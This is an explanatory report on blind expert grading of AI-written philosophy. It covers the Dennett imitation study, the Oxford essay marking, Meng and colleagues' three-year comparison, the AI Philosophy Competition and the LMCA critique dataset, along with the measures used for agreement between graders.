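# Blind expert grading of AI-written philosophy and the limits set by disagreement among experts

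## Why ask philosophers to grade AI writing without knowing who wrote it?

In blind grading, a reader scores a text without knowing who or what wrote it. Universities mark many exams this way, and many journals hide authors' names from the referees who advise on publication. Researchers and prize committees have now begun to use blind grading on philosophy written by large language models, the AI systems that generate text in reply to a prompt. Philosophers score a mix of human and AI texts and learn which are which only after the scores are in. The organizers want to find out how good the models are at philosophy, and they use this laborious method because the subject has no answer key.

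### Questions without an answer key

In mathematics, a researcher can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker will accept or reject every step. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open mathematical problems. A day later, in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, Weinberg (2026) asked readers of the philosophy news site Daily Nous whether philosophy faced a similar reckoning.

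*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no realistically accessible right answer to check against and no widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not, even if it is hard to find out. The definition concerns access to a right answer and leaves open whether one exists. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, mathematics can show whether a list of requirements contradicts itself, but which requirements a fair voting system ought to meet is a conceptual question.

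Weinberg points out that some philosophical problems are solvable at least in principle, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a prototype, Pensatura, that runs formalized arguments through the proof checker Lean. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, counts decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) among the most promising areas for AI because results there can be verified. But a proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises as written. It cannot settle whether the premises are true or whether the formal version captures what the philosopher meant, and those are usually the points in dispute.

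Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of how well AI handles tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof. Models are typically worse at these tasks because AI training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues note in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). Strohmaier, an optimist about AI in philosophy, wrote in October 2026 that there was not yet a well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. It is not obvious what would count as good documentation, since philosophers rarely agree that a person has solved one.

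Graders can judge arguments, which Cooper and colleagues hold is easier and less contentious than judging conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being overall. Bob could reply with a case like the trolley problem, in which people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than the consequences, or he could reply that the theory struggles when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A reader who has no idea whether utilitarianism is true can still assess these replies. Both are sensible if Alice has not already dealt with them. The infinity reply becomes nearly irrelevant if she has restricted her theory to finite cases. The trolley reply challenges a more central part of the theory, but it will always rely on intuition, whereas Bob can make the infinity reply very hard to dispute.

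In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes that people recognize good philosophy more easily than they produce it. For example, it is easier to know that Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. This claim is based on experience rather than measurement, and Bentham's Bulldog allows that it might stop being true at some level of skill. Below that level, philosophers have some basis for grading work that is better than their own.

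### Why hide the author

An ordinary reader has good reason to want the author's name, because nobody has time to check everything. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) presents the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that a human expert's authorship is itself evidence that a text deserves attention, and would still be evidence even if a machine had produced exactly the same words.

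This sensible habit, though, distorts any attempt to measure the quality of the words themselves. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument had always assumed that a hard passage by a human philosopher made sense and would be worth the effort, but lost that confidence when the passage came from an AI system. Two graders who brought those two attitudes to the same difficult paragraph could give it different marks.

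A little evidence comes from philosophy itself. Over three years, Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymized answers to philosophical questions and also interviewed them about AI. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the scholars consistently denied in interviews that AI had any philosophical standing, yet in their blind evaluations credited it with forms of originality usually associated with human work. The group was small, and the two findings do not strictly conflict, since a scholar can call an answer original and still deny that its source is a philosopher. A cleaner test would show graders the same text with and without a label saying who wrote it. Still, anyone relying on the interviews alone would have formed a lower opinion of the AI.

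### Essays, critiques and referee reports

The texts that philosophers grade come in three kinds, and a good one has a different job to do in each.

Cotton-Barratt's judging criteria for a prize on the automation of wisdom and philosophy included whether an entry tackled an important facet of the subject, whether it contained good analysis or valuable new ideas, and whether the writing was clear and succinct. An entry could therefore meet the second criterion through either analysis or new ideas. Jonas Faria Costa, a judge for a school essay prize, drew a similar distinction in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Think Essay Prize Shortlist Announced*, where he remarked that the great entries were of two types, some analytical with a classic structure and others very creative. How a grader weighs those qualities could decide how AI fares, because sceptics, as Strohmaier reports, complain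 that models dwell on technical, minor points and struggle to produce innovative insights. This already matters in practice, since Maximilian Noichl estimated in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the choice of detection software and on how many false alarms one tolerates.

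A critique is a text that argues against a position, which is a text that defends some claim. It has to target something the position depends on, and it has to undermine what it targets. Cooper and colleagues, who built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of critiques scored by experts, score these two requirements separately, as centrality and strength. In one of their examples, a position argues that AI can remember everything and that this makes it *potentially* very dangerous. A critique replies that a perfect memory does not *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. This counterexample may succeed completely, so the critique is strong, but it refutes a claim the position never needed, so its centrality is very low. An appeal to authority ("most philosophers reject this") earns nothing for strength. Graders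 also mark whether a critique's statements are correct, whether its meaning is clear, and how much of it is padding.

A counterexample is an especially compact critique, a case that fits a proposed definition but not the concept, or fits the concept but not the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a language model produce counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts while another copy repaired the definitions. Human experts judged that many of the counterexamples failed. A language model acting as judge accepted roughly twice as many as the humans did, which is one reason to have philosophers do the grading.

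A referee report advises a journal editor on whether to publish a paper. It should describe the paper accurately, separate the faults that matter from those that don't, tell the author how to repair them, and make a recommendation that fits its findings. Grading a report takes extra time because the grader has to know the paper too. Weinberg writes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) that AI-written reports have already appeared in philosophy. Human referees don't provide a fixed standard for judging them. In Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026), a doctoral student describes a submission for which one reviewer seemed generally positive but suggested substantial revision, while the other suggested rejection.

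### One exercise from start to finish

A team might want to know whether a current model writes ethics essays as well as doctoral students do. The team would first collect essays from both, on the same questions and at the same length. If it prompted the model fifty times and kept the best essay, but took whatever the students handed in, the scores would partly reflect the team's selection of essays.

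The next step is to remove the names and everything else that identifies the author. The Marc Sanders Foundation's 2027 prizes in philosophy of mind offer a model. One prize is for essays by humans alone, and the other is for essays that may include AI assistance. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that entrants for the AI-assisted prize must cut any remark that would disclose who they are, whether a model helped, or which model it was. However, the prizes are separate competitions, so a judge who knows which prize an essay has entered already knows something about its origin. Our imaginary team would mix its two sets of essays together.

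Even with names removed, a text's style can still reveal that an AI wrote it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified AI-written research proposals 79% of the time on average, though nobody had told them what proportion of the texts were AI-written.

The team then recruits a panel, the group of experts whose scores it will combine, and decides who reads what and what to tell them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a test in machine learning in which the reviewers knew that some of the submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. Telling them this is probably the honest approach, but it encourages graders to try to identify the AI-generated work.

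Each panel member now scores the essays alone, using a rubric that lists the qualities to score and defines what each score means. Cooper and colleagues found that scoring a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes, and a full essay takes much longer. The team looks up who wrote each essay only after all the scores are in, then compares the average scores for people and machine.

### Two graders and five essays

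To see what can happen at that last step, suppose Ruth and Omar each give the same five essays scores out of ten. People wrote essays A, B and C, and an AI system wrote D and E, but neither grader knows this.

| Essay | Author | Ruth | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | human | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | human | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | human | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| D | AI | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| E | AI | 4 | 4 | 4 |

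Ruth gives the humans an average mark of 7 and the AI system 5. Omar gives the humans 5 and the AI system 6. Averaged across both graders, the humans lead by half a mark, a gap that one more grader could easily erase or double.

Ruth and Omar rank essays A, B and C in the same order, but Omar gives each one two marks fewer. This doesn't affect a comparison among those three essays as long as both graders read all of them. It matters a great deal if they divide the work. If Ruth reads only the human essays and Omar only the AI ones, the human essays lead by a full mark, and if they swap piles, the result is a tie. The graders disagree more deeply about essay D, which Omar thinks is the best of the five and Ruth rates level with C.

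Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between graders or from chance. If Ruth and Omar had given identical marks, all of the variation would have come from the essays, but a good part of it came from which of them was grading.

The true score of an essay is the average it would get from an unlimited number of comparable graders, so nobody ever observes it. The 7 for essay D is a shaky estimate from two people, neither of whom gave it a 7. Even the true score may not match the essay's philosophical merit, since it depends on the kind of grader.

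That gap concerns validity, which is whether the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. Ruth and Omar both gave essay E a 4. The essay may be weak, or it may be an original piece in an unfamiliar style that both of them misread, in which case they agree but are both wrong. The rubric can also be at fault. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) traces some differences in models' scores to the rubric's ambiguous wording and thin coverage of moral considerations, rather than to the models' abilities.

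### Disagreement, and agreement of the wrong kind

One difficulty with this kind of grading is that experts disagree, as the table shows. The more they disagree, the larger the difference between human and AI writing must be before a panel can detect it.

The other is that graders may reward views they share. Suppose essay D defends a conclusion that Omar has argued for in print. His 8 might then reflect the quality of the reasoning or his pleasure at seeing his own view defended, and Omar himself may be unable to tell which. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on competence rather than agreement, but concedes that a sufficiently wrong answer is sometimes evidence of bad reasoning. Philosophers often disagree about which answers are wrong enough to count.

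The scores Cooper and colleagues collected include such a case. The position is that lacking money does not make a person less free, because only active interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call people unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 on a scale from zero to one. The scores differed because the raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own intuitions influenced such ratings, and that the examples people find compelling often fit the conclusions they accept. They found that differing interpretations of the texts caused much more of the disagreement, though they add that other raters might have produced other results.

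That last qualification matters because organizers can choose a panel whose members think alike. The AI Philosophy Competition aims "to gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI" (quoted in Weinberg, *A Request from an AI*, 2026). Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) called its panel good but skewed toward fairly technical areas of philosophy. If graders from those areas share a taste for a certain kind of argument, they will all tend to give it high marks, and the inter-rater reliability will look excellent.

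## What have blind tests of AI-written philosophy essays found?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a blind test in which a large panel of professional philosophers scores full-length essays by people and by current AI systems. The closest is a small study of answers to set questions. Its graders, who all had some training in philosophy, scored professors higher than the AI in 2023 but lower in 2025. Other experiments addressed a different question or a subject other than philosophy, and the results of a competition for AI-written philosophy are not due until the end of January 2027.

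### Telling Dennett from a language model

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested whether experts could tell a famous philosopher's writing from a machine's. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by giving it extra training on most of Daniel Dennett's books and articles so that its output would resemble them. Dennett then wrote answers of 40 to 122 words to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. The team asked the model the same questions and kept four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short and two that were unsuitable for other reasons, but did not select answers for quality.

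For each question, 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from among the model's four. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The team had predicted that the experts would score at least 80%, but they scored 51%. On the same test, 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog scored 48%. Ninety-eight members of the public, who answered five questions each, scored 24%, which is not reliably better than guessing.

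Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose this task because philosophical quality is hard to measure, and they treat the experts' difficulty in identifying Dennett's answers as indirect evidence that the model's answers were good. This evidence is weak because a reader can identify an author without judging how good the text is. The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, getting 80% and 76% right. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model had mostly used surnames, so the first names identified him for reasons unrelated to the quality of his answers.

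Readers can also mistake a flawed AI-written answer for a philosopher's own. When asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, Dennett joked that the best method was still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven picked an answer from the model which said that some existing robots already have beliefs, probably because it seemed closer to Dennett's early work. Eight others picked an answer which denied that a chess computer has some superior kind of internal representation, though hardly anyone would think that needed denying. The experts had to find the answer that sounded like Dennett, and a confused answer can sound like him. Even a brilliant defence of the immaterial soul would have failed this test, since Dennett rejected that view.

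The participants also rated each answer for resemblance, which doesn't measure its quality. Experts rated how much it resembled Dennett, and members of the public rated how much it resembled "a real human philosopher". Experts gave one of the model's answers about consciousness 1.20 out of 5. The public gave the same answer 3.59, well above the 3.11 they gave Dennett's own answers on average.

### Oxford markers and Old English poetry

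Revell, Yeadon and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, collected marks for quality, though the essays were about Old English poetry, not philosophy. They were commentaries of the kind first-year English students at Oxford learn to write, on the content and style of a short passage from a poem such as *Beowulf*. The team gathered 28 student commentaries that predated ChatGPT and generated 48 more with GPT-4, now an old model. They discarded eight of the AI essays as clearly unsuitable, for example because they were bulleted lists or dealt with the wrong passage. Experienced Oxford markers (seven by one count in the paper, nine by another) graded the remaining 68 on the usual British scale, where 60 to 69 is an upper second and 70 or more is a first.

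The students averaged 63.57 and the AI 60.46. If there were no real difference between them, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten (p = 0.10). Chance could therefore explain the gap, but this does not show that the two groups were equally good.

Each essay had a single marker, so one severe marker could change the result. The same person gave two of the AI essays very low marks, 25 and 30. Without them, the AI average would be about 62.2, and more than half of the gap would disappear. Some low marks may also have been a reaction to AI authorship. One AI essay confused Beowulf's fight with Grendel with his later fight with Grendel's mother, and its marker identified it as AI-written and failed it. Revell and colleagues suggest that identifying it as AI-written may have contributed to the fail, since the essay met some of the criteria reasonably well.

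They also report a low intraclass correlation, a common measure of inter-rater reliability, of about 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, no two people marked the same essay, so the figure cannot measure how closely two markers would have agreed about one.

The markers' comments suggest a bigger difference between the AI and student essays than their marks do. The markers praised the AI essays for structure and academic tone, and the student essays for close attention to individual words and for knowledge of the wider poem and the scholarship on it. One marker correctly identified which essays were written by AI, explained how they could tell, and still gave the student essays an average of 65 and the AI essays 62.

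It is uncertain how much of this carries over to philosophy. Both subjects call for close reading and argument, but a marker of poetry commentaries can check many claims against the poem. For example, one AI essay illustrated alliteration with a phrase that had none. A philosophy marker more often has to decide whether an argument is convincing, with nothing comparable to check it against.

### Professors against GPT, three years running

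*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores from a study in which 16 philosophy scholars gave interviews about AI over three years and also scored AI answers alongside human ones. The term "scholars" is loose here, because when the study began, nine of the 16 were students, three of them undergraduates, and only four were professors.

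Each year the graders proposed questions that they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. One asked for a rigorous argument that people have free will, and another asked for a comparison of Taoist non-action with the Stoic ideal of living in accordance with nature. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one randomly chosen question, and an OpenAI model answered every question. The graders then scored the anonymized answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using a rubric they had designed.

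| Year | AI model | AI average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI led on all six qualities. Its lead was widest on coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and narrowest on originality (3.8 against 3.6), with argumentative rigor (4.4 against 3.9) and philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) in between. Organization was also the AI's strong point at Oxford, but there it trailed on other qualities. A reader who is impressed by an answer tends to mark it up on everything, so the six leads are not independent evidence.

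This is the best direct evidence from philosophy, but it has serious weaknesses. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about six US dollars, so the professors had little incentive to write their best. Because the AI answered every question and each professor only one, the two averages may cover different mixtures of easy and hard questions. The professors' average also rose from 3.45 to 3.91, although the same eleven people took part throughout. They may have improved, the questions may have become easier, or the graders may have become more generous. The comparison within each year is therefore more informative than the rise from one year to the next.

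Meng and colleagues say their statistical analysis is still under way, and they publish averages, which don't show how far the graders agreed. Their paper also includes a chart of completion times for human, AI and combined work that matches nothing in the method they describe. The results make it unlikely that these readers thought GPT-4.5's answers were much worse than the professors', but the exact size of its lead is not very reliable.

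The graders scored the AI highly but still denied in interviews that it could do philosophy. Meng and colleagues suggest that the rubric missed things the participants cared about, such as authenticity and the courage to commit to a value. Weinberg suspects that the participants also shifted their standards a little. However, the participants wrote the rubric, and it covers a good deal of what they said they valued. For example, one of them said that real insight lies in questioning a question's premises, and the rubric's top score for depth already mentions challenging the question's foundations. But other things they valued, such as lived experience of confusion and suffering, are facts about the author, which blind grading deliberately leaves out.

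### Full-length papers without blind human scores

Journal referees often don't know who wrote a submission, but published AI-written articles don't show how often such work passes blind review, because nobody knows how many AI-written papers the journals turned away. Weinberg reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some philosophy journals and that peer-reviewed ones have published AI-written articles, including a largely AI-authored one that a journal published on purpose. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on a sample of 11,954 published papers and concluded that it is not uncommon for AI-generated text to get into decent journals. However, detection software cannot show whether a person or a machine came up with the argument.

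A Japanese system that generates whole papers is better documented. Takeshita and Matsuda (2026), in *AI哲学者* ("AI Philosopher"), built software that writes a commentary of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 words on a given philosophy article. The software first generates five ideas and develops the one it rates highest. It then plans the paper paragraph by paragraph, writes an outline, and drafts the text, with one round of criticism and revision at each stage. Each paper costs about a dollar to generate with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Takeshita and Matsuda used one of their own articles as the target so that they could assess the commentaries in detail.

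Takeshita and Matsuda ran the system five times with each of three models, and GPT-5.2 then scored the papers using a published rubric for philosophy papers. GPT-5.2's own papers did best, scoring 85 or more out of 100. To check for self-preference, Takeshita and Matsuda repeated the scoring with the older GPT-5, which also ranked GPT-5.2's papers highest. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking. But the results don't show that philosophers would score the papers as highly, and there were no human papers for comparison. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment with counterexamples, the language model judge was far more lenient than the human experts.

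The five GPT-5.2 papers were also much alike, in that all of them criticized the target article's reasoning and used similar ideas. Takeshita and Matsuda read the commentaries themselves and found the summaries hard to distinguish from a human researcher's. They thought the criticism was well organized and clear about the article's weak points, but sometimes too shallow. They made these judgments knowing that the papers were AI-generated, and they plan a blind evaluation under conditions closer to peer review.

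### The AI Philosophy Competition

Human experts judge the first AI Philosophy Competition, organized by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley. Entries closed on 31 October 2026. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. Entrants could give the AI some guidance, but the essays had to be primarily AI-generated, and entrants had to explain in a methodology report how each essay was produced. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran. First prize is $3,000, and a separate pool of $5,000 rewards creative methods.

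The amount of human help could vary widely. An autonomous AI agent could enter if a human custodian supplied a real name and email address. Weinberg heard from one such agent, Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words but was having trouble with the custodian rule. At the other extreme, a philosopher could have spent weeks guiding a model through many drafts. The methodology reports should help the judges tell these cases apart.

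The competition can show how good AI-generated philosophy gets when people try hard to produce it, but not what a model typically produces, because entrants can choose which essays to submit. Suppose one in 200 of a model's essays is excellent. An entrant who generated 1,000 would have about five excellent ones and, if able to recognize them, could submit the best three without the judges seeing the rest.

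The results also won't compare AI with people, because the pool contains no essays written mainly by humans. The judges know this and can only compare an entry with their general sense of good human work. The philosopher Brian Leiter joked on Leiter Reports that if the judges found AI-assisted formal epistemology as good as the "real thing", departments could stop hiring formal epistemologists. To support such a finding, the organizers would have to mix in human essays on the same topics without telling the judges which were which.

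Leiter chose formal epistemology because the panel leans toward technical areas, where he thinks one might expect language models to do better. Entrants could choose their own topics, and anyone who looked at the list of judges had some reason to choose a technical one. If the winning essays turn out to be technical, this could reflect the models' strengths, the judges' interests or the entrants' strategy. High marks for such essays would also be poor evidence of AI's ability in other areas, such as the history of philosophy.

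The Marc Sanders Foundation's AI-assisted prize for 2027 comes closer to a comparison in one respect, because the judges could be reading some entirely human essays without knowing which they are. Weinberg reports that entrants may use AI but need not. The foundation lets authors decide whether their paper counts as AI-assisted, so the scores could be used to learn something about AI only if the foundation also recorded how much each author had used it.

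### Pfau's ranking test

Jacob Pfau proposed a test that includes human work. He posted it as *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* on Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. He asked whether AI could produce ideas on a par with those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard online reference work.

Pfau planned to recruit three judges in late 2025, each with a philosophy degree or studying philosophy. Each judge would read four summaries of less than a page. Three would describe ideas from the encyclopedia that the judge did not already know, and one would describe an original idea from an AI, which Pfau would select for its chance of success. The judge would rank the four by how impressive they would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI would pass the test if at least two of the three judges ranked its idea above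 last place.

Using summaries is sensible because it removes many of the clues in an AI's style and focuses the judges on the idea instead of the prose. The summaries would also describe earlier views on the subject, so judges could tell how new the idea was. The human ideas in the comparison would be strong, since an encyclopedia mostly covers ideas that other philosophers have found worth discussing.

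The pass mark, though, is very generous. Suppose the AI's ideas are exactly as good as the encyclopedia's, so that each of the four is equally likely to come last. The AI then has a 3/4 chance of avoiding last place with any one judge. The chance that it does so with all three is (3/4)³, or 27/64. The chance that it does so with exactly two is 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4), also 27/64, where the 3 counts the judges who could rank it last. Its total chance of passing is 54/64, or about 84%.

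An AI with worse ideas would also have a good chance of passing. If half of all judges ranked its idea last, twice as many as would be expected among equally good ideas, it would still pass 50% of the time. A pass would therefore be weak evidence that the AI's ideas were as good as the encyclopedia's. A fail would be stronger evidence that they were worse, since an equally good AI would fail only about 16% of the time.

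Traders on Manifold Markets put the chance of a pass at 15%. Pfau does not appear to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the test took place. If the traders were considering only the quality of the ideas, 15% corresponds to about three in four judges ranking the AI last, but some traders may have doubted that Pfau would run the test.

Under a stricter rule that required the AI's idea to finish in the top two with at least two judges, an AI whose ideas were just as good as the encyclopedia's would fail half the time. With only three rankings, any threshold will either pass many weaker AIs or fail many that are just as good.

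## How have experts graded philosophical objections written by people and by AI?

LMCA, the dataset of critiques mentioned earlier, is the closest anyone has come to grading philosophical objections on a large scale. Its experts have scored well over a thousand critiques, some by people and some by AI models. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alex Kastner of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did most of the work. They wanted to test AI graders by comparing a model's scores with an expert's, so they did not set up a comparison of human and AI writers. But they measured how closely experts agree about philosophical arguments, which the essay studies did not manage to do, and recorded what happened when the experts discussed their disagreements.

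### Judging an argument by what it replies to

The team's premise is that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, which holds only if graders can see what an argument is replying to. Every critique in LMCA therefore comes with the position it responds to, and raters score how much the critique weakens that position as written.

One position is that choosing a deaf embryo during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. The deaf child would not otherwise have existed, so on this view the choice harms nobody. Many people find that persuasive, but person-affecting views have well-known difficulties. The raters had to decide whether to take the critique at face value or mark it down for those difficulties. They tried to strike a balance but did not always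 agree on where it lay. If the position had discussed person-affecting views, they would have known better what the critique needed to address. This kind of grading works best when the position explains much of its background, which short positions often don't.

Graders can hardly score a critique without judging its conclusion when the critique only disputes a contested claim. For example, if a position depends entirely on the existence of God and the critique argues only that there is no God, a grader has to take a view on whether God exists to score the critique.

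### Where the critiques came from

Descriptions of LMCA give different totals because the dataset has grown. The team's paper covers 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings from six people. Models wrote 478 of the critiques and people wrote 473. The release that Cooper and colleagues announced in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. In *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the dataset's makers called an early version "half-baked" and said they had over 1,000 rated critiques and were willing to share about 500.

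The detailed results on agreement between experts all come from the original LMCA paper, and no second paper about the dataset seems to have appeared. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used LMCA to check whether a kind of training had damaged their models' reasoning, and they cite only the original paper. They date it to 2026, though its newest model is GPT-5, from August 2025. Their copy of the dataset held 763 critiques by people and 287 positions, so different users of LMCA may not be working with the same texts.

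The positions range from a single line to essays of many pages. The team adapted 18 from DebateBench, a collection of transcribed debating competitions, and six from a similar collection of Catalan debates about surrogacy. A few began as questions from the American law school admission test, which often asks what would refute a given argument. Others are blog posts on technical topics such as decision theory. The subjects include ethics, politics and risks from AI, so LMCA contains both philosophy and other arguments that nobody can settle by experiment.

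The team used AI graders to screen the critiques that models produced, and added critiques on which the best AI graders disagreed. This makes good use of the experts' time, because if every AI grader already rates a critique as worthless, having an expert spend ten minutes confirming it reveals little about which grader is better. But it also means the AI critiques in LMCA are not a representative sample of what the models wrote.

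According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the experts' time was scarce and some critiques took more than half an hour to rate. At ten minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take about 357 hours.

In the August 2026 release, Cooper had rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and Oesterheld rated those 16. Setting aside one rating per critique leaves 679 ratings, at least 150 of which belong to about 50 critiques that four or more people rated. At most about 40% of the critiques can therefore have a second expert's rating, so for most critiques the expert score is one person's rating.

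### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One of the paper's examples concerns the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that purely factual premises can never establish what anyone ought to do. The position offers a counterexample, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

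The conclusion follows from the premises, as granted in the critique. The critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", so the argument doesn't derive obligations from facts alone.

This is a mistake, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that Bertie should stay single, or that nobody has any obligations, can accept it. Similarly, "Aunt Dahlia believes in ghosts" contains the word "ghosts" but doesn't commit the speaker to their existence.

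Three experts gave the critique an overall score near 0. Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, gave it 0.9. The model praised it for "recognizing the hidden ought in Premise 1" and judged that it nearly refuted the position. It also gave the critique full marks for clarity and found no padding. Those two scores are reasonable, since the critique is short and easy to follow. But the model misjudged whether the objection succeeds, which mattered most.

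A better critique would target the second premise. If some of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are about what people ought to do, then anyone who says that all her beliefs are true seems to be endorsing moral claims, so the premise may not be purely factual. Philosophers could argue about that for a long time, but they can see that the original critique fails without settling the argument or deciding whether Hume was right. The example therefore suits the team's assumption very well, and the team naturally picked it for its clarity, but many of the critiques in LMCA are harder to score.

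### Measuring how far apart two graders are

The team measures disagreement with a loss, a number that is 0 when two people's ratings of a critique are identical and rises towards 1 as they move apart. For a reasonably clear critique, half of the loss comes from the gap between the two overall scores and half from the gaps between more specific scores. The most important specific score is the proportion of the position that the critique refutes, which the team calculates by multiplying centrality by strength.

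The team multiplies the scores for how strong a critique's case is and how central its claim is, because raters often can't tell which of the two scores a weakness should lower. Suppose a critique shows that a voting system fails an unimportant test. One rater might say that it makes a strong case for a peripheral claim, and another that it makes a weak case against the system as a whole. They agree about how much damage the critique does, and multiplying each rater's two scores gives about the same result.

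Cooper's and Kastner's grades for a critique about housing show how the loss is calculated. The position being criticized is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary, because segregation traps minorities in poor areas. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override this right even for the sake of equality. Cooper gave the critique 0.45 overall and Kastner gave it 0.70. This gap of 0.25 is weighted by a half, so it adds 0.125 to the loss. Cooper thought the critique refuted 0.50 of the position and Kastner thought 0.70, a gap of 0.20 that is weighted by a fifth and adds 0.04. Their scores for correctness, 0.87 and 0.75, differ by 0.12, which is weighted by a tenth and adds 0.012. They agreed on everything else, so the total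 loss is 0.177.

The next table compares three experts' ratings with Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques. It also gives the loss for GPT-5, the best model the team tested in 2025, though newer models have done better.

| Expert | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Expert's average loss | GPT-5's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
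| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

On average, two experts' grades were a little closer than Cooper's and Kastner's were on housing. The difference is still noticeable, because a gap of a quarter of the scale in the overall grade separates a critique that poses a significant problem from one that goes a long way towards refuting the position.

GPT-5's ratings were further from Cooper's than any of her colleagues' were, but not by a great deal. Its loss was about 50% larger than Oesterheld's and 28% larger than Kastner's. The margins of error for Kastner and GPT-5 overlap, so the evidence that Kastner was closer than GPT-5 is weaker than the evidence that the other two colleagues were. Cooper later corrected some of the first ratings used here, so part of the loss in every row comes from her own mistakes.

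### Before and after eight hours of discussion

To see how well experts could agree if they tried, the team chose 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52. Two other researchers rated fewer: Lukas Gloor the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. They all rated without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed their disagreements, in writing and in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and revised their scores.

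The team used the average of everyone's final ratings as its best estimate of the right answer. It then measured how far each expert was from that average before and after the discussion.

| Critiques | Experts' losses before discussion | Experts' losses after discussion | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.169 |
| The 23 that all six experts rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.153 |

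Discussion brought the experts' ratings much closer together. Before it, on the 23 critiques that everyone rated, the ratings of the expert furthest from the final average were barely closer to it than GPT-5's. Afterwards, every expert's ratings were far closer to the average than GPT-5's.

The experts' ratings are close to the average partly because each expert's own final rating is included in it. With four raters, that rating makes up a quarter of the average, so an expert's distance from the average of the other three would be about a third greater than the distance in the table. GPT-5 did not have this advantage because its ratings were not included.

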